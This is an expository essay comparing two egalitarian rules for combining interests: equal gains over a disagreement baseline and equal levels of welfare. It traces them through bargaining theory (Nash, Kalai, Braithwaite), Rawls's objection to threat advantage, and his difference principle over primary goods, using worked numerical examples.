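# Equal gains over a baseline or equal levels of welfare: two egalitarian rules for combining people's interests

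## The two rules and a case in which they disagree

Groups often have to settle on a single outcome for all their members. Business partners divide a profit, a couple chooses a city to live in, two governments fix a tariff. Because the members want different things, whoever decides (an arbitrator, a legislature, the members themselves) needs a rule for combining their interests. A utilitarian picks the outcome with the largest total welfare, however it is distributed. Egalitarians care about the distribution, but the word "egalitarian" covers two rules that can select very different outcomes. One rule gives everyone the same gain in welfare over what they would have had without a joint decision. The other makes people's final levels of welfare equal, or makes the lowest level as high as possible.

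The equal-gains rule comes from bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how people divide the benefits of an agreement. Ehud Kalai characterized the rule in 1977. The concern with levels is prominent in large part because of the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gave priority to the least advantaged people in society.

### Welfare, baseline and gain

The *welfare* $u_i$ of person $i$ is a number that measures how good an outcome is for her. The *feasible set* contains every combination of welfare numbers that the group could bring about. The *baseline* $d_i$ is the welfare person $i$ has if the group makes no joint decision; bargaining theorists call the list of everyone's baselines the disagreement point. Her *gain* from an outcome is $u_i - d_i$.

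Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates these terms with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff the country will charge on imports from the Union during accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. Each side's baseline is its welfare in that case. Each possible agreement yields a pair of welfare numbers, and the feasible set consists of these pairs together with lotteries over them and over disagreement. Bargaining theorists usually assume that at least one feasible outcome makes everyone better off than the baseline. They also assume *free disposal*, meaning that the group can lower one person's welfare without affecting anyone else's, at least down to the baseline.

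An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about the baseline by walking out. This motivates the requirement of *voluntary participation* (game theorists say "individual rationality") that nobody end up below the baseline. Anyone predicting what self-interested bargainers will do can hardly leave this requirement out. Kıbrıs considers it desirable for an arbitrator too, but that view needs an argument, since an arbitrator with authority could impose a loss on someone and might have good reason to.

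### Equal gains, equal levels, maximin and leximin

The *equal-gains rule* selects the best feasible outcome in which everyone gains the same amount over the baseline. With $S$ for the feasible set, Kıbrıs writes it as

$$\max_{u \in S,\; u \ge d} \; \min_i \,(u_i - d_i)$$

Among the outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline, the formula selects the one in which the smallest gain to any person is largest. For two people, a graph with one person's welfare on each axis shows this choice. A 45-degree line drawn upward from the baseline point gives both people equal gains, and the selected outcome is where the line reaches the edge of the feasible set.

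The *equal-levels rule* selects the best feasible outcome in which everyone has the same absolute welfare. In the picture, the 45-degree line now starts at zero for both people, and the baseline does not affect the choice.

Requiring exact equality doesn't help us choose between two unequal outcomes. The economist Amartya Sen made this point in his 1979 Tanner Lecture, *Equality of What?*, and examined the usual way of ranking such outcomes. *Maximin* chooses the outcome whose worst-off person is best off. *Leximin* adds a tie-break. If the worst-off people in two outcomes are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with three people. Maximin ranks (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6) equally because the lowest number in each is 1, while leximin ranks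 each outcome above the one before it.

Sen derives leximin from a preference for equality and a principle of dominance. The preference for equality applies when one pair of welfare numbers lies inside another. For example, the numbers in (3, 2) lie between those in (10, 1), so (3, 2) is more equal, and someone who cared only about equality would prefer it. Under the dominance principle, an outcome is better if its welfare numbers are higher, whichever person holds which number. Together these imply leximin, provided that the ranking covers every possible combination of welfare numbers and that the ranking of any two outcomes depends only on welfare in those two outcomes.

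He also points out that under leximin the size of the sacrifice makes no difference, and neither does the number of people who make it. Leximin puts (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1), for example. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, describe this as absolute priority for the worse off. Most contemporary theorists of distribution find it implausibly extreme, according to Nebel and Stefansson in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*. That is a serious objection, but it gives no reason to prefer equal gains, because the formula above is also a maximin formula, with gains in place of levels. Under that formula, a huge gain for one person can't make up for even a slight reduction in the gain of the person who gains least.

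### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben can divide 20 units of welfare between them in any way they like. If they don't agree, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 12. These baselines add up to 14, so agreeing gives them 6 more units in total.

The equal-gains rule divides those 6 units equally and gives (5, 15), with Ana's welfare first. The equal-levels rule gives (10, 10), which leaves Ben 2 units below his baseline. Maximin over the whole feasible set also gives (10, 10), since any other division leaves one of them with less than 10. But if Ben may refuse, he must have at least 12, which leaves at most 8 for Ana. Maximin subject to voluntary participation therefore gives (8, 12).

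| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 5 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal levels (and maximin without voluntary participation) | 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Maximin with voluntary participation | 8 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Each of the three answers faces an obvious objection. Under (5, 15), Ana still has only a third of what Ben has. Under (10, 10), Ben is worse off than he would be without an agreement. Under (8, 12), he loses nothing, but Ana gets all the benefit of an agreement that needed his consent. Utilitarianism doesn't choose among the three, because every full division of the 20 units has the same total. John Nash's rule, the best known in bargaining theory, maximizes the product of the two gains. It again gives (5, 15), because taking a unit from one person always adds exactly one unit to the other's welfare.

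The two rules can disagree even when neither would make Ben lose. Suppose the total grows from 20 units to 100 and the baselines stay at 2 and 12. Equal levels now give (50, 50), which is above both baselines, so voluntary participation rules nothing out and maximin gives (50, 50) with or without it. Equal gains give (45, 55). This preserves Ben's baseline lead of 10 units, and would do so however large the total became, although the lead shrinks relative to what the two of them have. Someone who objects to (45, 55) is therefore objecting to the preserved lead, not to a lack of consent.

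### Subtracting the baselines

The two rules are still closely related. The equal-gains rule always gives the same result as subtracting each person's baseline from all of her welfare numbers, applying the equal-levels rule, and adding the baselines back. After the subtraction, Ana and Ben both start at 0 and have 6 units to share, so the equal-levels rule gives (3, 3). Adding the baselines back gives (5, 15), the equal-gains answer.

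The rules therefore give the same result whenever the baselines are equal. If Ana and Ben would each have 2 without an agreement, both rules give (10, 10), because adding equal gains to equal baselines produces equal levels of welfare.

Bargaining theorists often simplify a proof by setting all baselines to zero, which makes the two rules give the same answer. This may be one reason why people confuse them. *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories* (Chambers and Echenique, 2014) introduces the egalitarian solution as the division that maximizes the utility of the worst-off person, and notes that it is "commonly identified with" Rawls. The formal definition, a few pages later, maximizes the smallest *gain* over the disagreement point. The two descriptions agree in the part of the paper where everyone's disagreement point is zero. Where disagreement points vary, the paper calls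 the idea "equal gain", at least for people with the same utility function, and it is no longer a rule about the worst-off person. In the case above, Ana is the worst-off person, and (5, 15) is the worst of the three answers for her.

Income tax shows how the two rules differ in practice. Under the principle of equal loss, which John Stuart Mill championed, every taxpayer loses the same amount of utility by paying the tax. Chambers and Echenique show that a test for equal gains also serves as a test for equal loss. An equal-loss tax leaves the welfare gap between a rich and a poor taxpayer unchanged. A government that wanted equal levels would have to tax the rich taxpayer until the gap closed.

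### When equality wastes welfare

Exact equality and maximin agree about Ana and Ben because the two can pass welfare to each other unit for unit. Suppose instead that they have only two options:

- Option A: (4, 4)
- Option B: (5, 9)

Exact equality requires option A, although both people are better off under option B. Maximin selects option B, because the worst-off person has 5 under B and 4 under A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Derek Parfit's "levelling-down objection" is that egalitarians must see something good in a move from B to A, even if they judge the move bad all things considered.

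Free disposal reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it. If Ben can throw welfare away, (5, 5) becomes feasible and exact equality selects it. Ana does as well as under option B, but Ben loses 4 units, which benefits nobody. Maximin treats (5, 5) and (5, 9) as equally good, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of (5, 9). Equalizing gains has the same problem, because the numbers in the example are also gains when both baselines are zero. Kıbrıs accordingly describes Kalai's rule as only weakly efficient on most problems, meaning that no alternative would make *everyone* better off, but one may still make someone better off without making anyone else worse off.

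### What the choice depends on

The choice among (5, 15), (10, 10) and (8, 12) depends on what the baseline is and whether it deserves respect, what one has to compare between people, and what the rule should equalize.

Ben's 12 units might come from years of work on his own land or from a fence he put around the only well. The welfare numbers can be the same in both cases. If they are, every bargaining rule in Kıbrıs's survey gives the same answer, because the rules treat two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point as one problem. Whoever applies the equal-gains rule must therefore decide beforehand whether 12 is the right baseline for Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly this reason for doubting that bargaining theory can deliver justice, since a disagreement point that reflects the parties' strength in a state of nature leaves little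 room for redistribution. Baselines are also hard to know. Sen observes that total utility can in principle be observed, while marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of income, depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. He was writing about utilitarianism, but the same difficulty applies to baselines, because once Ana and Ben have an agreement, nobody can observe how they would have fared without one.

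Both rules require comparing welfare between people. The outcome (10, 10) is equal only if Ana's 10 and Ben's 10 stand for the same level of welfare, and gains of 3 each are equal only if her 3 and his 3 are the same amount. Saying that Ana is worse off than Ben means, roughly, that it is better to be Ben than to be Ana. Economists often use welfare numbers only to record what each person prefers, and doubling all of one person's numbers doesn't change that record.

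Rescaling one side's welfare numbers changes the outcome under the equal-gains rule, as the tariff negotiation shows. Let the tariff $t$ run from 0 to 1, with welfare $1-t$ for the European Union, $t$ for the candidate, and zero for both if the talks fail. The equal-gains rule sets the tariff at one half. Now double the European numbers to $2(1-t)$. European preferences stay the same, but the tariff that equalizes gains rises to two thirds. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, finds a division at the core of bargaining theory between Nash's solution, which treats utilities as numbers without meaning of their own, and the egalitarian solution, which requires them to have a concrete meaning. The equal-levels rule also needs comparisons between people, but of who is better off rather than who gains more from a change.

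Finally, the numbers need not measure welfare. Sen notes that people often attribute to Rawls the criterion of maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person, although Rawls measured advantage by primary goods (rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect). Even leximin over primary goods may not be his view. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, argue that he gave priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group, which includes more people than the strictly worst off. In Sen's example, a disabled person gets less welfare than others from the same income. Leximin over welfare gives that person more income, whereas leximin over primary goods makes no adjustment for the disability. The choice of measure also matters for gains, because equal additions to two people's incomes are unequal additions to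 their welfare if one of them gets less welfare from each unit of income.

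## Early bargaining theory and the objection to threat advantage, 1950 to 1971

Formal bargaining theory began in 1950 with a paper by the mathematician John Nash. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He restricted himself to the simple case in which neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. His solution is the product rule that gave (5, 15) for Ana and Ben:

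$$\max_{u \in S,\; u \ge d} \; (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

### Why Nash's rule ignores comparisons of welfare

Nash did not start from the product. He listed four conditions and proved that only this rule meets all of them:

- *Pareto optimality*: no other agreement would make one person better off without hurting the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the two positions are interchangeable, both people get the same.
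- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or the zero point of one person's welfare numbers does not change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some agreements turn out to be unavailable but the chosen one is still possible, the choice stands.

Kıbrıs gives a short proof for two people. Scale invariance lets us rescale both people's numbers so that the baseline is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair of numbers can then add up to more than 2, since otherwise some agreement near (1, 1) would have a larger product. We then enlarge the feasible set to a symmetric one in which 2 is still the highest total. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (1, 1) from this larger set, and contraction independence requires it to make the same choice from the original set.

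Scale invariance is the condition that separates Nash's rule from the egalitarian ones. When the European Union's welfare numbers double in the tariff negotiation, the equal-gains tariff rises but Nash's stays at one half, because doubling one side's numbers doubles every product of the two sides' gains and leaves the order of the products unchanged. This makes sense if the numbers only record preferences, including preferences among gambles, since preferences determine neither a unit nor a zero point. But it also means that Nash's rule couldn't use a comparison of welfare even if one were available. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti imagines an arbitrator who knows that one man gains twice as much from being able to play the trumpet as another does from being able to play the drums. Mariotti thinks the arbitrator should use this knowledge in deciding how much each may play, but it makes no difference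 under Nash's rule.

Attitudes to risk do make a difference. In another version of the tariff negotiation, Kıbrıs makes the candidate country more averse to risk by changing its welfare from $t$ to $\sqrt{t}$. The tariff under Nash's rule then falls from one half to one third, which favours the Union. In general, a bargainer does better under this rule when the opponent becomes more risk-averse. This may describe bargaining well, but it is an odd principle of fairness, because people with little to fall back on often have good reason to avoid risks.

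### The pianist and the trumpeter

Neighbours can usually affect each other without consent, so Nash's simple case doesn't cover them. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations where threats can matter. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite took up such a situation in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in December 1954. Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, proposed a way to arbitrate between Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who live in adjoining flats and disturb each other when they play. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers the reverse. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

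The following illustrative welfare numbers fit this description of the two men, and applying Braithwaite's method to them yields exactly his division.

| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |
| Both play | 1 | 2 |

The method needs a common unit of welfare. Suppes (1958), in a review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains how Braithwaite obtained one. Each man has a prudential strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible whatever the other does, and a counter-prudential strategy, which keeps the other man's best possible result as low as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each man gains the same amount by switching from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while the other stays prudential. Luke's prudential strategy is to play on a random quarter of evenings,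 and his counter-prudential strategy is to play on nine tenths. Matthew's are to play on a fifth and on five eighths. Luke gains 2.21 by switching and Matthew gains 2.7625, so multiplying all of Matthew's numbers by 0.8 makes the gains equal.

In a common unit of welfare, Luke is 4.6 ahead of Matthew when Luke plays alone, 4 behind when Matthew plays alone, 1.2 ahead when neither plays and 0.6 behind when both play. Braithwaite's method, which in this part follows an earlier scheme by Howard Raiffa, treats these differences as outcomes of a contest in which Luke tries to raise the difference and Matthew tries to lower it. Each does better in the contest by playing, whatever the other does, so it ends with both playing and Matthew 0.6 ahead. The arbitrator then keeps that difference fixed and makes both men as well off as possible by having them take turns playing alone. Luke gets 17 evenings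 in 43. His welfare rises from 1 when both play to about 5.19, and Matthew's rises from 1.6 to about 5.79, so each gains about 4.19.

Braithwaite's answer is therefore an equal-gains solution, reached more than twenty years before Kalai characterized the rule. Its baseline is an evening of piano and trumpet together. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds that noise less. If we take silence as the baseline instead, equalizing gains reverses the division, giving Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17.

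Suppes admired Braithwaite's project but doubted the common unit. Braithwaite defended the unit almost entirely with geometrical arguments about symmetry, and Suppes didn't think two quarrelling neighbours would accept an arbitrator's advice on such grounds. He wanted the unit to follow from simple principles that did not assume it. The complaint about threats is separate and would remain even if everyone agreed on the unit.

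### Rawls's objection

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, raised that complaint in a footnote. He pointed out that Matthew's larger share comes purely from his preferring both playing to neither playing. He then changed the example so that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays sonatas on the violin. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. "Certainly something has gone wrong", Rawls wrote. J. R. Lucas published a similar objection to Braithwaite in 1959.

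Rawls returned to the case in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, where he writes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". In the revised edition, Rawls (1999) argues from the purpose of principles of justice. They must order conflicting claims. Trial by combat also does that, and its ordering might even be perfectly consistent, but people accept principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. The ordering must therefore depend on relevant facts about people that are independent of their social position and their capacity to intimidate and coerce.

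His diagnosis also changed between the two versions. In 1958 he said Braithwaite's analysis lacked the concept of morality. In the later book he says it lacks a definition of the status quo that is acceptable from a moral point of view. The later diagnosis is more precise and concerns the baseline.

### Sen's unemployed worker

Amartya Sen argues in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that an unemployed worker may be ready to accept very low wages, but that this doesn't make the wages fair. His objection doesn't depend on anyone making threats. Rawls cites Sen's discussion as showing that Nash's solution has a similar ethical defect.

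Sen's case of the worker extends the objection beyond threats of harm. Matthew, the trumpeter, can make Luke's evening worse than if Matthew had never moved in, whereas an employer who declines to hire someone merely leaves him as he was. The worker's case therefore belongs to the simple kind that Nash treated in 1950, in which neither person can affect the other without consent. Keeping threats of harm out of the baseline would answer the objection in Matthew's case but not in the worker's.

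### What the objections hit

One might hope that the fault lies in multiplying gains, in which case an egalitarian could avoid it by equalizing them. The musicians show otherwise. This table gives Luke's share of the evenings under both formulas and both baselines:

| Baseline | Equal gains | Nash's product |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 17 in 43 (40%) | 1 in 14 (7%) |
| Neither plays | 26 in 43 (60%) | 13 in 42 (31%) |

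Luke does worse under the product formula than under equal gains, partly because he already gains a good deal just from the noise stopping. But under either formula he loses a large share of the evenings when the baseline changes from silence to noise. Matthew's tolerance of noise helps him under equal gains too, and Rawls was criticizing an equal-gains division.

The drummer's case shows this without any formula for dividing gains. If the baseline is both men playing, the drummer already has everything he wants, so voluntary participation requires that he play as often as he likes. Maximin subject to voluntary participation can't help the violinist either. Helping him would require a different baseline, or permission to push the drummer below the present one.

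Sen's worker can fare even worse under equal gains than under Nash's rule. Suppose he and an employer can produce goods worth 1, of which he gets a wage $w$. The employer's welfare is $1 - w$ with a contract and 0 without one. The worker's is $2\sqrt{w} - 1$ with a contract and $-1$ without one, so the first part of the wage does him the most good. These are the wages that follow:

- Nash's product: about 0.33
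- Equal gains: about 0.17
- Equal levels: about 0.54

The equal-gains wage is low because even a small wage relieves a lot of hardship, so the worker's gain soon matches the employer's. If each unit of the wage did him still more good, the equal-gains rule would pay him less. The equal-levels rule pays him more because it takes account of how badly off he was to begin with. If he has an unemployment benefit of 0.1 that he loses when he takes the job, his wage rises to about 0.39 under equal gains and 0.48 under Nash's product, although his work produces no more than before. Sen objected to this kind of dependence on the worker's fallback.

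It is less clear whether the objections rule out every use of a baseline. Asking for a morally acceptable status quo suggests that some baselines would be acceptable, and Rawls's theory contains one. His *original position* is an imagined choice of principles by people who don't know their place in society, their talents or their aims. If they can't agree, they are left with general egoism, in which everyone advances their interests as they please. But nobody in that position knows whether egoism would suit them better than it suits others, so nobody can use it to bargain. A baseline that looks the same to everyone gives nobody an advantage, just as equal gains and equal levels give the same result when the baselines are equal.

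Rawls later described the excluded advantages more broadly. They include political power, wealth and native endowments as well as threats, according to a passage from his restatement of his theory quoted in Otsuka (2025), *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. If no such advantage may affect the agreement, hardly any unequal baseline is left for the equal-gains rule to start from. Ben's 12 units would be suspect even if he had earned them on his own land, because his ability to earn them depends partly on his native endowments. This is a much stronger claim than that Matthew shouldn't profit from noise, and the trumpeter example alone doesn't establish it.

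One reply to Rawls keeps Nash's formula but replaces the baseline. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* proposes that the agents use a moral rule to select disagreement points as rights, which is supposed to equalize their bargaining power. This reply accepts Rawls's diagnosis, and it makes the justice of the outcome depend mostly on the moral rule.

### Prediction, arbitration and justice

A different reply is that bargaining theorists never claimed to define justice. According to Kıbrıs, Nash offered his rule as a description of what bargainers do, to be judged by how well it fits real negotiations. The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Mariotti quotes, says that writers who read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration misunderstand his motives. In 1958 Rawls accepted game theory as mathematics and as a description of how rational egoists might behave, and sometimes do.

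This reply works for Nash but not for Braithwaite, who was giving advice. Suppes describes Braithwaite's lecture as an attempt to make precise the concept of fair play in a two-person arbitration. If an arbitrator only wants to end the quarrel on terms that both neighbours will accept, it is relevant that Matthew can put up with the noise. But if the arbitrator also calls those terms fair, Rawls's objection applies.

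Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but still defends Nash's solution as fair arbitration. He uses an impersonal test, which an outcome fails if another feasible pair of gains, either as it stands or with the two people's gains swapped, is better in both positions. Nash's rule always passes, because swapping two numbers leaves their product unchanged, and a pair that was better in both positions would have a larger product. Mariotti proves that no other scale-invariant rule always passes. But he applies the test to welfare net of the disagreement point, which already includes Matthew's advantage, so the test can show only that the division of the gains is impartial.

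Finding threat advantage repugnant doesn't explain why it can't be a principle of justice. Wage negotiations and commercial contracts reflect bargaining power under rules that most people accept. And if the purpose of morality is to make everyone better off than they would be without it, terms that ignore the parties' power may fail, since a powerful party might do better by refusing them. Social-contract theorists from Hobbes to David Gauthier have reasoned in roughly this way. Rawls's argument about force and cunning seems insufficient against them because it assumes a view of the purpose of justice that they reject.

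Rawls also says that just arrangements work to everyone's advantage. In *Justice as Fairness* an inequality is acceptable only if people in every position have reason to prefer their prospects with it to their prospects under a practice that lacks it, rather than to their prospects if cooperation broke down. He also assumes there that the parties are equal enough in power that none can dominate the others, which leaves little room for threat advantage. When power is very unequal, the stronger party can ask why equality should be the starting point. Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* later organized much of this dispute around two theories, justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality.

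## Rawls's alternative: levels of primary goods, 1971 to the present

Rawls's own proposal for sharing the benefits of cooperation, the *difference principle*, does not depend on what people could get by refusing to cooperate. In *A Theory of Justice*, he allows better-off people to have higher prospects if and only if this helps to improve the prospects of the least advantaged. Where several schemes meet this condition, society should aim for the one that is best for the least advantaged, which is maximin applied to people's levels of advantage.

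The difference principle ranks below two other requirements. Everyone must first have the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, so a government can't restrict poor people's speech to raise their incomes. Society must then secure fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same chance of success, whatever class they were born into. Rawls meant the difference principle to apply to a society's main institutions, including its tax system and property law, and not to each private dealing, such as how a pianist and a trumpeter divide their evenings.

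Rawls leads up to the difference principle by asking what is wrong with a free market in which every career is legally open to everyone. Under textbook conditions such a market is efficient, by which Rawls means Pareto optimal, but so are many other arrangements. Even serfdom can be efficient, if any reform would make the landowners worse off. Which efficient outcome a market reaches depends on the wealth and talents people bring to it, so no one can call the outcome just without also accepting that starting distribution. Rawls had objected to Braithwaite's arbitration on much the same ground. Fair opportunity reduces the influence of class, but it leaves incomes dependent on inherited talent, which Rawls considers just as arbitrary. The difference principle lets talented people earn more only where that helps those who have least.

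### Why primary goods

A person's prospects are the primary goods they can expect over a whole life. The two prior requirements equalize liberties and secure fair opportunities, so in the simplest version of the theory the least advantaged are the people with the least income and wealth.

One reason for this measure is that citizens can check it. They disagree about religion and about what makes a life go well, and they can't observe each other's happiness. If tax policy depended on estimates of happiness, every group could dispute the figures, and Rawls expects such disputes to cause mistrust. Income and rights can be observed and are useful for almost any plan of life. Some defenders of welfare accept the practical point. The philosopher Richard Arneson prefers equal opportunity for welfare in theory but allows that governments may have to use primary goods as a rough proxy for it (quoted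 in Peffer, *What is to be Distributed?*, 1998).

Rawls's second reason is that adults bear some responsibility for their aims. Suppose Carla and Dev have 20 units of income to share. Carla gets one unit of welfare from each unit of income. Dev enjoys only rare wines and elaborate meals, and gets only a third of a unit from each. Maximin over welfare gives Dev 15 units of income and Carla 5, so each has 5 units of welfare. Maximin over income gives them 10 each. On Rawls's view, Dev can adjust his tastes to the income he can fairly expect, and Carla shouldn't get less income because he hasn't. Ronald Dworkin later built a theory of equality around this kind of responsibility.

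Peffer describes the opposite problem, which is that poor people sometimes lower their expectations until they are fairly content with very little. Under a rule that equalized welfare, their contentment could be a reason to leave them poor, whereas their low income still counts under Rawls's measure.

People can govern their tastes only to some extent, though, as Peffer himself says. The argument from responsibility supports refusing to compensate Dev for tastes that he chose or could change, but it doesn't show that a person's welfare is irrelevant when she had no control over what reduced it.

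### Disability and the index

Now suppose that Dev has ordinary tastes but also a disability, and that two thirds of whatever he receives goes on care, so he again gets a third of a unit of welfare from each unit of income. Maximin over welfare again gives him 15, and maximin over income again gives him 10. Many people would want to give Dev more when he has a disability than when he has expensive tastes, but under either measure he receives the same amount in both cases.

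The economist Kenneth Arrow raised this difficulty in his 1973 discussion of *A Theory of Justice*. Someone with haemophilia needs costly treatment to be as safe from bleeding as other people, so giving everyone the same income would leave that person worse off. Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but then he would have to say how much income makes up for a given amount of ill health, and people differ about that. Arrow thought that any index of several goods would bring back the comparisons between people that the list was meant to avoid.

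Sen took the case of disability further in *Equality of What?*. He argued that Rawls focused on goods when he should have looked at what goods do for people. Sen proposed equalizing *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, feed and clothe oneself, and take part in the life of the community. On this view, food matters because it keeps people alive and healthy enough to do other things, and some people need more of it than others to get the same result. This measure can distinguish the two versions of Dev, since only the disabled one lacks a basic capability.

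The capability approach is less helpful once everyone has the basic capabilities. Peffer objects that it then gives no guidance on how to distribute the remaining resources, and cites G. A. Cohen's remark that whether someone can run a mile hardly matters to justice. Peffer would guarantee everyone's basic needs first, then apply the difference principle, in its leximin form, to income, wealth and leisure above that floor.

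Rawls kept revising his theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* lists *Justice as Fairness* (2001), subtitled *A Restatement*, as the last of the restatements. His reply to Sen there divides the cases:

- Differences in ability above the level that people need for ordinary work and citizenship call for education and fair opportunity, with no adjustment of anyone's share.
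- Illness and accidents that push people below that level for a time call for medical care. Legislators can count such care as part of the income of the least advantaged, and should extend it until spending more would lower that group's prospects overall.
- Rawls sets aside disabilities so severe that a person can never take part in social cooperation in the normal way. He says we have duties to these people, but that he doesn't know whether his theory can be extended to them.

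The reply works well for a broken leg. Everyone in the least advantaged group can have the same expectation of care, although those who fall ill will receive more. Haemophilia is a harder case because it is present from birth, and some people know they will need treatment all their lives. Rawls can still include the treatment, since he attaches expectations to social positions and not to individual medical histories. Sen's objection still applies to the people Rawls sets aside.

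Rawls has a better answer to the problem of the index. Because the basic liberties are equal and come first, nobody has to decide how much income would make up for losing the vote. He adds that we only have to know who the least advantaged are and which package of goods it would be rational for them to prefer, not how much better off one group is than another. But if one group has less money and another has less authority at work, we have to weight money against authority to decide which group is least advantaged.

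The same problem arises when Rawls considers people who choose to surf all day and would therefore count among the poorest. He suggests including leisure in the index and treating the surfer's eight extra free hours a day as worth as much as everything that the least advantaged full-time workers have. This keeps surfers from claiming support, but the definition of primary goods doesn't determine how much leisure is worth relative to the other goods.

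### What economists changed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls's book led economists who studied redistribution to take maximin seriously alongside the utilitarian sum. But they usually applied it to utility, and took some time to realize that Rawls had meant it for primary goods. Their models also tend to leave out the two requirements that Rawls ranks above the difference principle.

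Substituting welfare for primary goods makes no difference if everyone gets the same welfare from the same bundle, because whoever has the smallest bundle then also has the least welfare, and maximin selects the same scheme under either measure. Many economic models assume something close to this for simplicity. But when people differ in their needs or tastes, the two measures can select different schemes. Maximin applied to welfare gives Dev the gourmet 15 of the 20 units, while Rawls's version gives Dev 10. Objections to maximin that depend on expensive tastes therefore apply to the economists' version rather than Rawls's.

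### Equal division as a baseline

Although the difference principle concerns levels of primary goods, Rawls also has a baseline. In the diagram he uses to explain the principle, the origin is a hypothetical state in which everyone has the same primary goods. A curve rises from there as society lets some people earn more, because higher pay covers the cost of training and encourages people to take on demanding work. The less advantaged also gain until the curve turns down. Beyond that point, the more advantaged gain at their expense.

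Five schemes illustrate the pattern. Each pair lists the less advantaged group's primary goods first and the more advantaged group's second.

| Scheme | Lowest level | Smallest gain over (5, 5) | Smallest gain over (2, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | −7 |
| (7, 10) | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| (8, 14) | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| (7, 20) | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| (5, 24) | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Exact equality requires (5, 5), which is worse for both groups than (7, 10) or (8, 14). Maximin and maximizing the smallest gain over equal division both pick (8, 14). The two rules always agree when everyone has the same baseline, so they would still pick (8, 14) if the equal starting point were 3 instead of 5. Rawls accordingly says that we don't need to be able to identify the initial equal arrangement.

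With a baseline of (2, 12), maximizing the smallest gain picks (7, 20) over (8, 14). Both groups would also gain from (8, 14), by 6 and 2, so the more advantaged group could complain only that it gains less than the other, not that it ends up below its starting point. Raising its gain from 2 to 8 leaves the people who have least with 7 units instead of 8.

A smaller inequality in the baseline would have made no difference. Under (8, 14) the more advantaged are 6 ahead. If their lead at the baseline is no more than 6, the less advantaged gain no more than they do at (8, 14), and since no scheme gives the less advantaged more than 8, no scheme can raise the smallest gain. If the baseline lead exceeds 6, the more advantaged have the smaller gain, and a society that could choose any point on the curve would move past (8, 14) to increase it. (With only these five schemes to choose from, the answer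 changes only when the lead exceeds 7.) For any two groups, an unequal baseline makes the equal-gains answer differ from the maximin result only when the baseline is more unequal than that result.

The two rules also differ in whether people's starting points matter. Rawls's "least advantaged" are whoever has least under a given scheme, so they may be different people under different schemes. The difference principle doesn't protect a group merely because it used to do well. Suppose one tax law gives nurses 8 units and builders 14, while another gives nurses 14 and builders 7. The difference principle favours the first law because 8 is more than 7. Maximizing the smallest gain requires knowing what each group had before. If nurses had 12 and builders 2, the second law wins, because the first would leave nurses 4 units worse off.

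### The reciprocity argument

Although the equal starting point drops out of the calculation, Rawls uses it to justify the principle to both groups. In the 2001 book, he argues that free and equal citizens would start from equal division and depart from it only on terms acceptable to those who gain least. In the table, they would agree to move from (5, 5) to (7, 10) and then to (8, 14), since both groups gain each time. Going on to (7, 20) would lower the prospects of the less advantaged. Rawls calls the falling part of the curve the "conflict segment" and describes the difference principle as an agreement not to enter it. At the stopping point, nobody is better off at the expense of those who are worse off.

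Rawls also makes an argument about trust. The more advantaged hold most positions of authority, so they are best able to push society into the conflict segment. By publicly accepting the difference principle, they assure everyone else that they won't keep trying to renegotiate. Rawls concedes that the case for the principle is less decisive than the case for the basic liberties, and that he hasn't shown his reciprocity condition to be the only suitable one. The philosopher Jeppe von Platz has since proposed four eligible principles of reciprocity, including strict equality, utility and the difference principle.

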